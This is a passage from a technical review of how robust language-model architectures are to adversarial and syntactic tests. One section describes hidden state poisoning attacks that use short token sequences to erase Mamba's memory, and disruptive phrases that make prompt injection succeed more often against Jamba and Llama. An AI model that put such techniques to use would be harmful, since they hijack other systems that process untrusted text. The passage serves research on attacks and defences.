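| Average GLUE accuracy | 85.8 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| Average AdvGLUE accuracy | 72.3 | 74.2 | 72.9 |
| Relative fall | 15.7 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| Attack success rate, word-level | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Attack success rate, sentence-level | 16.3 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Accuracy on human-written examples | 17.1 | 32.2 | 17.8 |

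The softmax model did best on clean text and worst on AdvGLUE. It also needed the most memory for fine-tuning, 57.8% of the graphics card's memory, compared with 47.8% and 43.2% for the other two models. MatMul-free LM narrowly led on word-level perturbations, while gated linear attention led on sentence-level perturbations and, by a wide margin, on examples that people had written to fool models.

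Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Transformer++'s four GLUE scores average 85.05, not the published 85.8, which would make its relative fall about 15%. For gated linear attention, Fan and Tao report relative falls of 27.5% on SST-2, 0.4% on QQP and 3.1% on MNLI, but the model's accuracies give 29.7%, 2.5% and 4.6%. These corrections do not change the ranking of the averages.

It is less clear which softmax model Fan and Tao ran. They describe a 2020 design, also called Transformer++, in which half the attention heads use convolutions. In research on gated linear attention, the same name usually means a transformer with the refinements of Meta's Llama models and without the convolutions. The model size and training data match the baseline used in that research, so they probably tested a Llama-style model. If so, the comparison is more useful, because most developers use similar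 models.

Gated linear attention beat Transformer++ by only 1.9 points on average. It led by 3.7 points on SST-2 and by 1.1 to 1.5 points on the other three tasks. Fan and Tao don't report the number of training runs or the size of their test set. If they used AdvGLUE's full hidden set, 1.9 points is about two standard errors, assuming the models' mistakes are independent. If they used the public portion, which is about a tenth as large, it is well under one standard error. Their accuracies are also surprisingly high. All three models' averages are more than 11 points above those Wang and colleagues reported for RoBERTa and DeBERTa across AdvGLUE's five tasks, even though RoBERTa and DeBERTa did better on clean GLUE. Fan and Tao may therefore have used an easier selection of examples.

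A static test set can also favour designs unlike the models used to build it. Examples selected for fooling BERT and RoBERTa may transfer better to another softmax model than to recurrent ones, even if a fresh attack on each model would succeed equally often. One of Fan and Tao's explanations for the word-level result is that removing multiplications hides the gradients such attacks exploit. A static set does not support this explanation, because the attackers finished the texts before these models existed and never used their gradients. Fan and Tao acknowledge that their explanations need further experiments.

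### Text that overwrites the state

A short phrase can erase most of what a fixed-size memory holds, a weakness that AdvGLUE does not test. If each token in the phrase multiplies Mamba's state by at most c, where c is below 1, at most cᵐ of the old state is left after m tokens. With c = 0.3, six tokens leave less than 0.1%. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, searched for six-token sequences with this effect. After the best one, the state in Mamba's first block was almost the same whether or not an informative text had come before the sequence (cosine similarity 0.997).

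To test the effect on answers, models were given the abstract of a scientific paper, a disruptive phrase, six unrelated abstracts, and then two true-or-false questions about the first abstract. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. The main comparison is between Mamba and Pythia, a softmax transformer. Both have 2.8 billion parameters, the same training text and the same context length. Seven fixed phrases cut Mamba's average score from 0.242 to 0.091, and five of them lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 5.0 to 8.1 points. One phrase that told the model to forget lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. A harmless phrase with the same form still lowered it by 5.4 points, so Mamba was not simply obeying an instruction.

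Pythia is a poor control despite the matched training, because its accuracy is close to chance and can hardly fall further. Its score rose from 0.033 to 0.053 (51.7% to 52.6% accuracy), which Le Mercier and colleagues describe as a 41% improvement, though their scores imply 59%. Because Pythia performed so poorly, they added SmolLM3, a capable 3-billion-parameter transformer. They also tested Mamba-2 and two hybrids, Jamba and Nemotron-3-Nano, which combine state-space layers with attention. The scores below come from prompts that included a reminder, just before the questions, to concentrate on the first abstract.

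| Model | Design | Score, no phrase | Average, seven phrases | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | state-space | 0.275 | 0.165 | 0.083 |
| Mamba-2 | state-space | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Pythia | attention | 0.058 | 0.086 | 0.000 |
| SmolLM3 | attention | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Jamba | hybrid | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | hybrid | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.683 |

SmolLM3's results show that a good transformer can ignore these phrases, but not that attention is the reason, because SmolLM3 also had further training to follow instructions and Mamba did not. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no open Mamba of similar size with such training, and they base their claim that the weakness is architectural on the mechanism. The evidence for the mechanism is good but incomplete. Most sequences optimized to overwrite the first block did less damage than the phrases written by hand.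 The damage followed the size of the vectors in Mamba's middle blocks much more closely (correlation −0.97 in one block), and searching for text that enlarged those vectors produced a more harmful sequence.

Mamba-2 shows why relying on fixed texts is risky. The seven phrases hardly affected it on average, but a search aimed at Mamba-2 found other phrases that reduced its score to 0.

### Hybrids

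Attention layers let a hybrid model access earlier words that its state-space layers have lost. This may be why Jamba kept its scores even though seven eighths of its blocks are Mamba blocks, but its 52 billion parameters and its instruction training could also explain the result. Nemotron-3-Nano was less consistent: its score rose with most of the phrases but fell to 0.683 with one.

Le Mercier and colleagues found one optimized sequence, containing a special token, that reduced the performance of both Jamba and Pythia to the level of guessing. SmolLM3 and two instruction-trained Llama models resisted it. These results do not show a division between recurrent and attention-based models.

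They therefore also tested prompt injection, in which text inside a document is meant to make the model carry out a different task. Putting several disruptive phrases before the injected instruction raised the attack's success measure from 0.490 to 0.743 for Jamba and from 0.403 to 0.510 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but lowered it from 0.272 to 0.165 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Results for each type of phrase suggest that this difference does not reflect a weakness specific to Jamba's hybrid architecture. The type that affected Jamba most when used alone multiplied the measure by 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama. The larger Llama's drop came from another type of phrase, which seems to have disrupted the injected instruction as well.

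Gated linear attention and Mamba, the two most similar models in these experiments, update their memories by nearly the same rule. But gated linear attention did best on AdvGLUE, while Mamba lost most of its small advantage over guessing when a disruptive phrase followed the abstract. Input length may explain much of this difference. AdvGLUE consists largely of single sentences and short pairs, which a fixed-size state can hold easily. In the other test, about 1,560 tokens of unrelated abstracts separated the disruptive phrase from the questions, and a model without attention could not look back at the first abstract to recover lost information.

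## Shortcuts in how models use word order and grammar

The designs described so far change how a network processes text or passes information between positions, but none contains any grammar. A model must learn from its training data that "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" differ in meaning, and it may learn a shortcut instead. One shortcut is to rely on which words appear and make little use of their order, so the model misses reorderings that change the meaning. Another is to associate a grammatical pattern with a subject area and answer from the pattern, so the model fails when the same question is phrased differently. Researchers have cited both failures as reasons to build syntax into the architecture.

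### Entailment from shared words

In natural language inference, a sentence often contains most of the words of the sentences it entails, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS around three shortcuts of this kind:

- **Lexical overlap:** a sentence entails anything made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
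- **Subsequence:** a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a sentence entails any complete phrase in its constituency parse, a tree that groups the words into nested phrases. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

The MultiNLI training set does little to discourage these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second does not, so a model could handle them with another shortcut, treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

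HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The shortcuts give the right answer for half the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. They trained four models on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention matches words between the two sentences and has no information about word order. ESIM uses an LSTM, and SPINN combines words in the order given by a parse tree that comes with the input. The fourth model was the base version of BERT. The HANS columns below show accuracy where the shortcut fails, averaged over the five templates for each shortcut.

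| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72.4% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77.3% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67.0% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" for almost every HANS example. Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, averaging 76% accuracy, but they did equally well whether or not the shortcut gave the right answer. Three linguists averaged 97%.

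SPINN did better on subsequences and constituents than the other two models that had no pretraining, even though it was the least accurate on MultiNLI. This is some evidence that built-in trees help, but the gains are small, and the parses SPINN received were generally correct. BERT never recognized that "The senators mentioned the artist" does not entail "The artist mentioned the senators". Earlier research had found that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blame the training data more than the architecture. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set removed most of the failures.

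Decomposable Attention was the exception, because it cannot learn word order from any training data. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (Kim, Malon and Kadav, 2018) illustrates why with the sentences "A large umbrella is being used by a woman" and "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". Both contain the same words, so the model must give them the same label. After training on thousands of such pairs, it recognized 50% of the reversed sentences as contradictions, compared with 98% for ESIM and 99% for a pretrained transformer.

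Those high scores overstate what ESIM and the transformer learned about grammar. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair identified 96% of the reversals, presumably because a sentence in which an umbrella uses a woman is implausible on its own. When Kim and colleagues swapped two people's names instead, that model identified only 16%. ESIM scored 62% and the transformer 75% on this harder test, which had only 69 examples.

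### Different scores from the same architecture

Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, compared several kinds of attack and found the syntactic ones especially effective against every model they tested. Their BERT-base scored 92% on sentence pairs that differ in a single word and 74% on the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. On HANS examples where the shortcut fails, it scored 55% for lexical overlap, 9% for subsequences and 23% for constituents. (They print 4.88% for the last figure, but the five scores behind it average 22.9%.)

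BERT-large scored 83%, 31% and 45% on the same examples, although its accuracy on MultiNLI was only 1.7 points higher. Chien and Kalita attribute the improvement to its additional layers. But BERT-large's layers are also wider, and two versions of BERT-base differed by even more on lexical overlap. McCoy and colleagues' version scored 16% on lexical overlap and Chien and Kalita's scored 55%, though both reached 84% on MultiNLI. On sentences with subject and object swapped, they scored 0% and 73%. The same architecture can apparently learn very different rules when the training data leave the choice so open, so a HANS score from one training run is weak evidence about a design.

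Further training can also change a model's HANS score while barely affecting its ordinary accuracy. MT-DNN is a version of BERT with extra training on several language tasks. When Chien and Kalita gave its large version a third pass through MultiNLI, its MultiNLI accuracy fell by 0.1 points, but its accuracy on the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail dropped from 47.4% to 42.5%.

Even the largest models failed on some types of sentences. BERT-large almost always labeled "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor" as entailing "The manager knew the athlete" (0.3% correct). It also wrongly labeled every test sentence that joined two claims with "or" as entailing one of them.

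### Shuffled sentences

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested models trained on MultiNLI on sentence pairs with shuffled words. They made 100 versions of each test pair, shuffling both sentences so that no word kept its original position. RoBERTa still predicted "entailment" for a pair in which "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats".

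RoBERTa gave the original label to at least one of the 100 shuffled versions for 98.7% of the pairs, compared with an accuracy of 90.6% on unshuffled pairs. The 98.7% figure means little, because a program guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. A better measure is the share of shuffled versions that keep the correct label, counting only pairs that the model labelled correctly in their normal order. This share would be 100% for a model that ignores word order and about 33% for one that guesses.

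| Model | Type | Clean accuracy | Shuffled versions with the same correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | pretrained transformer | 90.6% | 70.7% |
| BART-large | pretrained transformer | 90.2% | 68.9% |
| DistilBERT | pretrained transformer | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| BiLSTM | recurrent | 66.2% | 80.0% |
| InferSent | recurrent | 65.8% | 84.2% |
| ConvNet | convolutional | 63.1% | 77.3% |

When the words were shuffled, every model kept its label far more often than guessing would predict. Shuffling affected the two large transformers most, but DistilBERT scored about the same as the convolutional network, so attention alone does not explain the difference. The transformers had learned some local grammar. They were more likely to keep the correct label when the shuffled words had neighbours of the usual parts of speech, while the other models showed no such tendency.

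What a model should answer for a shuffled sentence is harder to decide. Shuffling the words neither preserves the sentence's meaning nor gives it a new one, and Sinha and colleagues point out that entailment is not defined for sentences without a meaning. A model might reasonably answer "neutral", spread its confidence evenly across the labels or try to reconstruct the original sentence.

Sinha and colleagues asked two experts to label 200 shuffled pairs. The experts scored 58% and 38%, which the paper describes as much worse than RoBERTa, but the test included only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa got right. On the half that RoBERTa had also labelled correctly before shuffling, the better expert scored 65%, give or take about ten points. RoBERTa's comparable score without this selection is 71%, so people may also be able to guess many of the answers from the words alone. RoBERTa's high confidence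 in its answers to shuffled text is a clearer fault.

Training can reduce this fault. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled text, and the share of pairs for which at least one shuffled version was labelled correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on unshuffled text. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023), models learned to put shuffled text in a separate "invalid" class and mostly stopped giving the original answer. These models can detect unusual word order, but they could do so without using order to work out who paid whom. HANS tests that ability more directly because its sentences are grammatical and have definite answers.

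The models in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier, and most learned inference from one dataset. Their scores are a poor guide to current language models, which train on far more text and usually receive a task as an instruction. HANS has also been public since 2019, so a recent model could score well partly because the HANS templates were in its training data.

### Grammatical patterns tied to a subject

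Models may also rely too much on grammatical form. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in training data. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If most questions with this sequence in the training data are about geography, a model may learn to give a geographical answer whenever a prompt has the same sequence.

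Shaib and colleagues test for this with five variants of a prompt.

| Variant | Example | Same pattern? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | yes | yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | yes | yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | yes | no |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | yes | no |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | no | yes |

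"France" is the right answer to the exact, synonym and paraphrase variants, but the other two don't make sense as questions. Shaib and colleagues report that a model still answered "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The model might only have memorized a link between Paris and France, so they also needed to test facts in a pattern from another subject.

They took facts of 17 kinds from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, and gave each kind its own sentence pattern. In the country pattern, one name "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the other. They kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the kind of fact. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on about 21,600 of these sentences and asked the models to complete facts. In-domain tests used the pattern from training, while cross-domain tests used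 the pattern of another kind of fact, such as a country fact in the genre pattern.

| Variant | 1B, in-domain | 1B, cross-domain | 7B, in-domain | 7B, cross-domain | 13B, in-domain | 13B, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
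| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 in-domain on both synonyms and antonyms, so reversing the meaning of the connecting words did not change its score. Its scores fell to 0.42 and 0.56 when the pattern came from another subject. The smaller models behaved similarly, so increasing model size did not remove the problem, though it helped with in-domain paraphrases.

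The experiment shows that a model can learn such a link, but its design made the link unusually useful. The wording was so vague that, apart from the name itself, the sentence pattern was almost the only clue to the kind of fact required. A careful reader told only that Paris has a relationship with something could not know that the required answer is "France". Part of the cross-domain loss may therefore come from unclear questions. In ordinary training data, one subject appears in many patterns, and the words usually make the question clear.

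The models apparently needed familiar words or a fluent sentence in addition to the sequence of parts of speech. In-domain accuracy was at most 0.24 on the disfluent prompts, even though these keep the same sequence.

### Tests on models already in use

Shaib and colleagues then tested existing models on Sentiment140, a sentiment task, and E-SNLI, a version of SNLI. The prompts came from FlanV2, a collection of training examples that puts many tasks into fixed templates. Each cell shows the in-domain score followed by the cross-domain score.

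| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, Sentiment140 | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Sentiment140 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Sentiment140 | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, Sentiment140 | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
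| OLMo-2 7B, E-SNLI | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, E-SNLI | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, E-SNLI | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 0.16 → 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, E-SNLI | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |

OLMo-2's fall from 0.85 to 0.48 on Sentiment140 synonyms is weaker evidence of the shortcut than it looks, because "in-domain" has a different meaning here. Shaib and colleagues did not know which examples had appeared with which templates in training, so they tried every exact template on each example and counted a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly and as cross-domain if it did not. A model will usually do better on a prompt that differs by a synonym or two from one it got right than on a prompt that closely resembles one it got wrong. Any model that is sensitive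 to phrasing would therefore show a gap, whether or not grammar caused it.

OLMo-2's other scores are more consistent with reliance on particular words than on syntax. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on syntax should do well in-domain on antonyms and disfluent prompts, while one that relies on particular words should do well only on the exact and synonym variants. OLMo-2 scored 0.85 on Sentiment140 synonyms but 0.46 on antonyms and 0.15 on disfluent prompts.

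Shaib and colleagues suggest memorization in Llama-4-Maverick because its scores hardly changed across domains. This holds for E-SNLI, but on Sentiment140 the model's antonym score fell from 0.67 to 0.22 and its paraphrase score rose from 0.50 to 0.67. The Sentiment140 test may have used very few prompts, since all of Llama's in-domain scores are multiples of one sixth and all its cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth, as they would be with six and nine prompts.

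Strangely, GPT-4o scored higher on E-SNLI when the instruction made no sense (0.89) than when synonyms preserved its meaning (0.44). Shaib and colleagues looked for the correct label anywhere in the output, so a confused answer that mentioned all three labels might have counted as correct. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

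### Whether models use the grammar they encode

Both shortcuts could occur in a model whose vectors contain a good deal of grammatical information. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small network trained to recover a sentence's parse tree from the model's vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may still answer without using it.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, tested this by adjusting an ambiguous sentence's vectors in small steps until the probe produced a different parse. They then passed the changed vectors through the model's remaining layers to see whether the answer changed. In "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", for example, "was" fits if only the dog is tall and "were" fits if "the girl and the dog" is a single phrase.

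This method can miss a real effect if the vectors contain the same information twice. If the probe learned to use one copy and the model uses the other, the adjustment changes only the probe's copy, and the model's answer stays the same. Tucker and colleagues found signs of such duplication in BERT, where half of each vector carried nearly as much information about a word's depth in the parse tree as the whole vector. They therefore trained the probe with dropout, which hides a random part of the input at each training step, to make it learn from every copy.

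With these probes, changing the parse shifted the answers of two BERT models in the expected direction. One filled in missing words, and the other answered questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Earlier probes had found no such effect in the question-answering model. Giving this model the correct parse also improved its answers to questions that depend on grammar.

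Replacing one parse with another never moved the probability of an answer by more than one percentage point in two BERT models for natural language inference. One was trained on MultiNLI alone and the other on MultiNLI and HANS. On a set of HANS prompts, the first scored 50% by always answering "entailment", and the second scored 99%. Training on HANS may thus have taught the second model to recognize the HANS templates without using syntax more generally.

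This is weaker evidence than the positive results. Both models answered "entailment" to all the ambiguous prompts, and if they gave that answer a very high probability, a small influence from syntax might not have shown. A model that already scores 99% also has little room to improve when given the correct parse. Still, the difference between tasks fits the HANS results, since training on question answering encouraged BERT to use syntax, which training on MultiNLI seldom did.

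A model's encoding of grammar can make it robust only if that encoding also stays stable when sentences are reworded. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2023) replaced up to three words per sentence with WordNet synonyms, chosen to disturb the parse as little as possible, and measured how much worse the probes became. It compared BERT and RoBERTa with GloVe and Word2Vec, which give a word the same vector in every sentence.

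Replacing up to two words lowered the share of correct links in the recovered trees by 16 to 28 percentage points for BERT, depending on the layer, 24 for GloVe and 11 for Word2Vec. Accuracy in finding the root, the word at the top of the tree, fell by 44 to 61 points across the models. BERT and RoBERTa did better on parts of speech, where the probes lost three or four correct words per sentence instead of six or seven. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that syntax in these models is brittle, and that vectors that depend on context are no more stable than those that don't.

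The probes may be responsible for much of this brittleness. A GloVe vector contains no information about the sentence around it, so the probe must model how the words fit together, and the losses for GloVe mainly reflect the probe's weakness. The probes for BERT had a similar design, with around 10 million parameters, and may have failed for the same reason. Some replacements were also poor. One changed "A windpipe cell" to "A trachea cubicle", the kind of wrong-sense synonym that Chiang and Lee found to be common in WordNet attacks.

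Fine-tuning can also weaken the grammar a model has learned. When La Malfa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film-review sentiment, the syntax trees their probes recovered from its vectors became less accurate as training went on.

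## Building syntactic trees into a transformer

A model that judges entailment by shared words, or picks an answer from a familiar sentence pattern, makes little use of how words group into phrases. One remedy is to build that grouping into the model. The strictest designs can combine words only in the order given by a parse tree. The loosest is an ordinary transformer with an extra training target that rewards tree-like vectors. Most of these designs improve scores on grammar tests, but few experiments have tested whether they make answers more robust.

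### Networks that follow the tree

In "the doctor near the actor danced", the last noun that an ordinary recurrent network meets before "danced" is "actor". A tree-structured network follows the sentence's constituency parse instead. At each branching point it applies the same learned function to the vectors of the two parts:

h(phrase) = f(h(left part), h(right part)).

It joins "near" to "the actor", joins the result to "the doctor", and only then combines the whole subject with "danced".

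McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, tested whether such a design changes the rule that a network learns. In one task, the network turned statements into questions. Turning "The dogs will sleep" into "Will the dogs sleep?" fits both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules produce different questions from "The dogs that can bark will sleep". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dogs that bark will sleep?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Will the dogs that can bark sleep?"

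When every training example fits two different rules, only a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, recounts that standard recurrent networks failed to learn the correct rule from such ambiguous data, while networks given parse trees succeeded. This is good evidence that built-in trees can determine which rule a model learns. But the task is artificial, and the successful networks needed parses supplied to them. SPINN, which also follows supplied parses, did only slightly better on HANS than the other models without pretraining.

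### Transformer Grammars

Tree-structured LSTMs have proved hard to train at scale. Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, therefore put the tree into a transformer, using brackets in the text and restrictions on attention. The result is a syntactic language model, which predicts a sentence together with its parse. It represents "the blue bird sings" as

(S (NP the blue bird NP) (VP sings VP) S),

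where S marks a sentence, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase. The model predicts brackets and words alike, from left to right.

When the model reaches the closing bracket "NP)", it attends only to the opening bracket, the three words inside and the closing bracket itself, and produces a single vector for the phrase. Later positions can use this vector but not the individual words. At "sings", for example, the model can attend to the opening "(S", the vector for "the blue bird", the opening "(VP" and "sings" itself, but not "blue". A mask enforces this by setting each forbidden attention score to minus infinity, which makes its softmax weight zero. The model processes each closing bracket twice, first to build the phrase vector and then to predict what comes next from the unfinished phrases and completed phrase vectors.

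Replacing "blue" with "azure" can therefore affect "sings" only through one phrase vector. That could make the model more stable if training teaches it to give both phrases nearly the same vector. It could also make an error harder to correct, because later positions cannot go back to the original words. Sartran and colleagues tested neither possibility.

They measured grammar with SyntaxGym, a set of tests that compare the probabilities a model assigns to certain words in related sentences. For instance, a full stop should be less probable after "If the artist slept" than after "The artist slept". They trained 100 models of each kind, with 252 million parameters each, on BLLIP, a dataset of about 40 million words of news text.

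| Model | SyntaxGym | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 69.5 | 31.2 | 23.1 |
| Words and brackets, ordinary attention | 80.2 | 29.8 | 22.1 |
| Transformer Grammar | 82.5 | 30.3 | 26.3 |

The perplexities of the two tree models are upper bounds, because the probability of a sentence is a sum over all its possible parses and Sartran and colleagues could add up only 300 of them.

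Putting brackets in the text, which needs no change to the transformer, accounted for 10.7 points of the 13-point gain on SyntaxGym. The attention masks added the other 2.3 points, a small difference but a reliable one, since each average covers 100 training runs. But on whole documents, the masks raised perplexity by 19% compared with the same brackets and ordinary attention. Predictions worsened most for rare words and for words that had appeared in an earlier sentence, which the masks had hidden inside phrase vectors.

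### Composing phrases without hiding their words

A Transformer Grammar builds a vector for each phrase and hides the words inside it. Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, separated these two features by training 16 models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on the same news text. They trained one model for each combination of four choices: whether each phrase has exactly two parts, whether the model predicts opening brackets or only closing ones, whether the transformer or a separate small network builds the phrase vectors, and whether the words stay visible afterwards.

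The five models below include the one closest to a Transformer Grammar. Summarization scores measure the overlap with summaries written by people.

| Model | SyntaxGym | Perplexity, documents | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 64.1 | 17.31 | 18.82 |
| Brackets, no phrase vectors | 73.1 | 19.97 | 20.88 |
| Phrase vectors, words hidden (Transformer Grammar) | 75.6 | 22.30 | 18.07 |
| Phrase vectors, words visible | 78.1 | 18.11 | 20.81 |
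| Best of the 16 on SyntaxGym | 82.4 | 24.15 | 16.02 |

Leaving the words visible improved the Transformer Grammar on all three measures. The design with the best grammar score hides the words, and it scored lowest on summarization of the eight variants Zhao and colleagues tested on that task. A higher grammar score evidently doesn't guarantee better performance on other tasks. Four other variants, which used the separate network on phrases with any number of parts, scored between 40.8 and 51.9 on SyntaxGym, well below the model with no trees.

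The tree models may have outscored the words-only model on summarization because they write better summaries, or because only they received a parser's trees for the document. The simplest tree model, which used brackets but no phrase vectors, scored highest on both summarization and dialogue.

### Pushdown layers and Syntax-BERT

Pushdown layers, which Murty, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, are less restrictive because they let the model attend to every earlier word. An extra component predicts how each new word attaches to the phrases so far. The model uses these predictions to compute how deeply each word is nested, and adjusts its attention scores to reflect that depth.

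The results for this design conflict. The original Pushdown model scored 82.3 on SyntaxGym, against 71.9 for a words-only transformer, and had a perplexity of 19.9 on BLLIP, against 21.6, according to figures collected in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2025). But when Wang, Tu and colleagues rebuilt it with 100 million parameters and different training text for *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), it beat the words-only model only on grammar, scoring 74.9 on SyntaxGym against 69.8. Its perplexity was worse, at 19.3 against 15.4, and it also did worse on summarization and yes-or-no questions. The rebuilt version may differ from the original in ways that affect these results.

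*Syntax-BERT* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds syntactic trees to an already pretrained model. It runs a parser on each input and makes one attention mask for each relationship and distance in the tree. One mask links words only to their parents, another only to their grandparents, and others link children or siblings at a given distance. With three relationships, distances up to 15 and two types of parse tree, each sentence gets 90 masks. The same BERT layer processes the sentence once under each mask, and a small added layer learns which of the 90 outputs matter for the task.

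The printed formula for the masks is flawed because it multiplies a forbidden attention score by 0 before the softmax. Since exp(0) is 1, the forbidden link keeps some weight and can even outweigh a permitted link with a negative score. The published software may apply the masks differently.

Adding syntactic trees to BERT-large raised accuracy on the inference set SNLI from 88.4% to 88.9%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 86.8% to 86.7%. The average over the GLUE tasks rose from 80.5 to 81.8. Much of that gain came from RTE, which has only about 2,500 training examples and improved from 70.1% to 74.7%. A transformer without pretraining gained more on the inference sets, 1.9 points on SNLI and 2.7 on MultiNLI, so BERT-large had probably already learned much of what the trees could add from pretraining.

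The trees do seem to account for the gains that remain. When Bai and colleagues replaced the syntactic masks with random ones, accuracy on the sentiment task SST-2 fell from 96.1% to 95.0%, almost the same as BERT-large's 94.9%. These scores are all for unaltered text. Syntax-BERT might do better than BERT on HANS, where grammar decides the answer, but Bai and colleagues did not test this.

### Trees that the model infers for itself

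A parser would be unnecessary if a transformer could discover phrases on its own. Tree Transformer, a 2019 design, attempts this by estimating how likely each pair of neighbouring words is to belong to the same phrase. Every word divides a probability of 1 between its left and right neighbours. The link between two neighbours, â, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that they assign to each other. Links can only grow stronger from one layer to the next:

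a (this layer) = a (layer below) + (1 − a (layer below)) × â.

The model multiplies the values of all the links between two distant words and scales their attention weight by the product.

Ginn pretrained a Tree Transformer the size of BERT-base on 51 million tokens and found that the links were close to 50% in the lowest layer, 75% in the next and 87.5% in the third. A model with no preference would produce exactly these values. If every word splits its probability evenly, â is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.5, then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, then 0.875. The network had mostly learned to favour nearby words in its lowest layers. For two words five places apart, the product of the links is 3% in the first layer but 72% in the fourth.

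Ginn could still extract trees from small differences between the links, but few matched linguists' analyses. In simple sentences, the model joined "the" to the noun before adding the verb 93% of the time. When an adjective came between "the" and the noun, however, it joined "the" to the adjective first in 82% of cases, so it may have tended to group the first two words. It kept a relative clause such as "that runs" as one phrase in only 5% of sentences.

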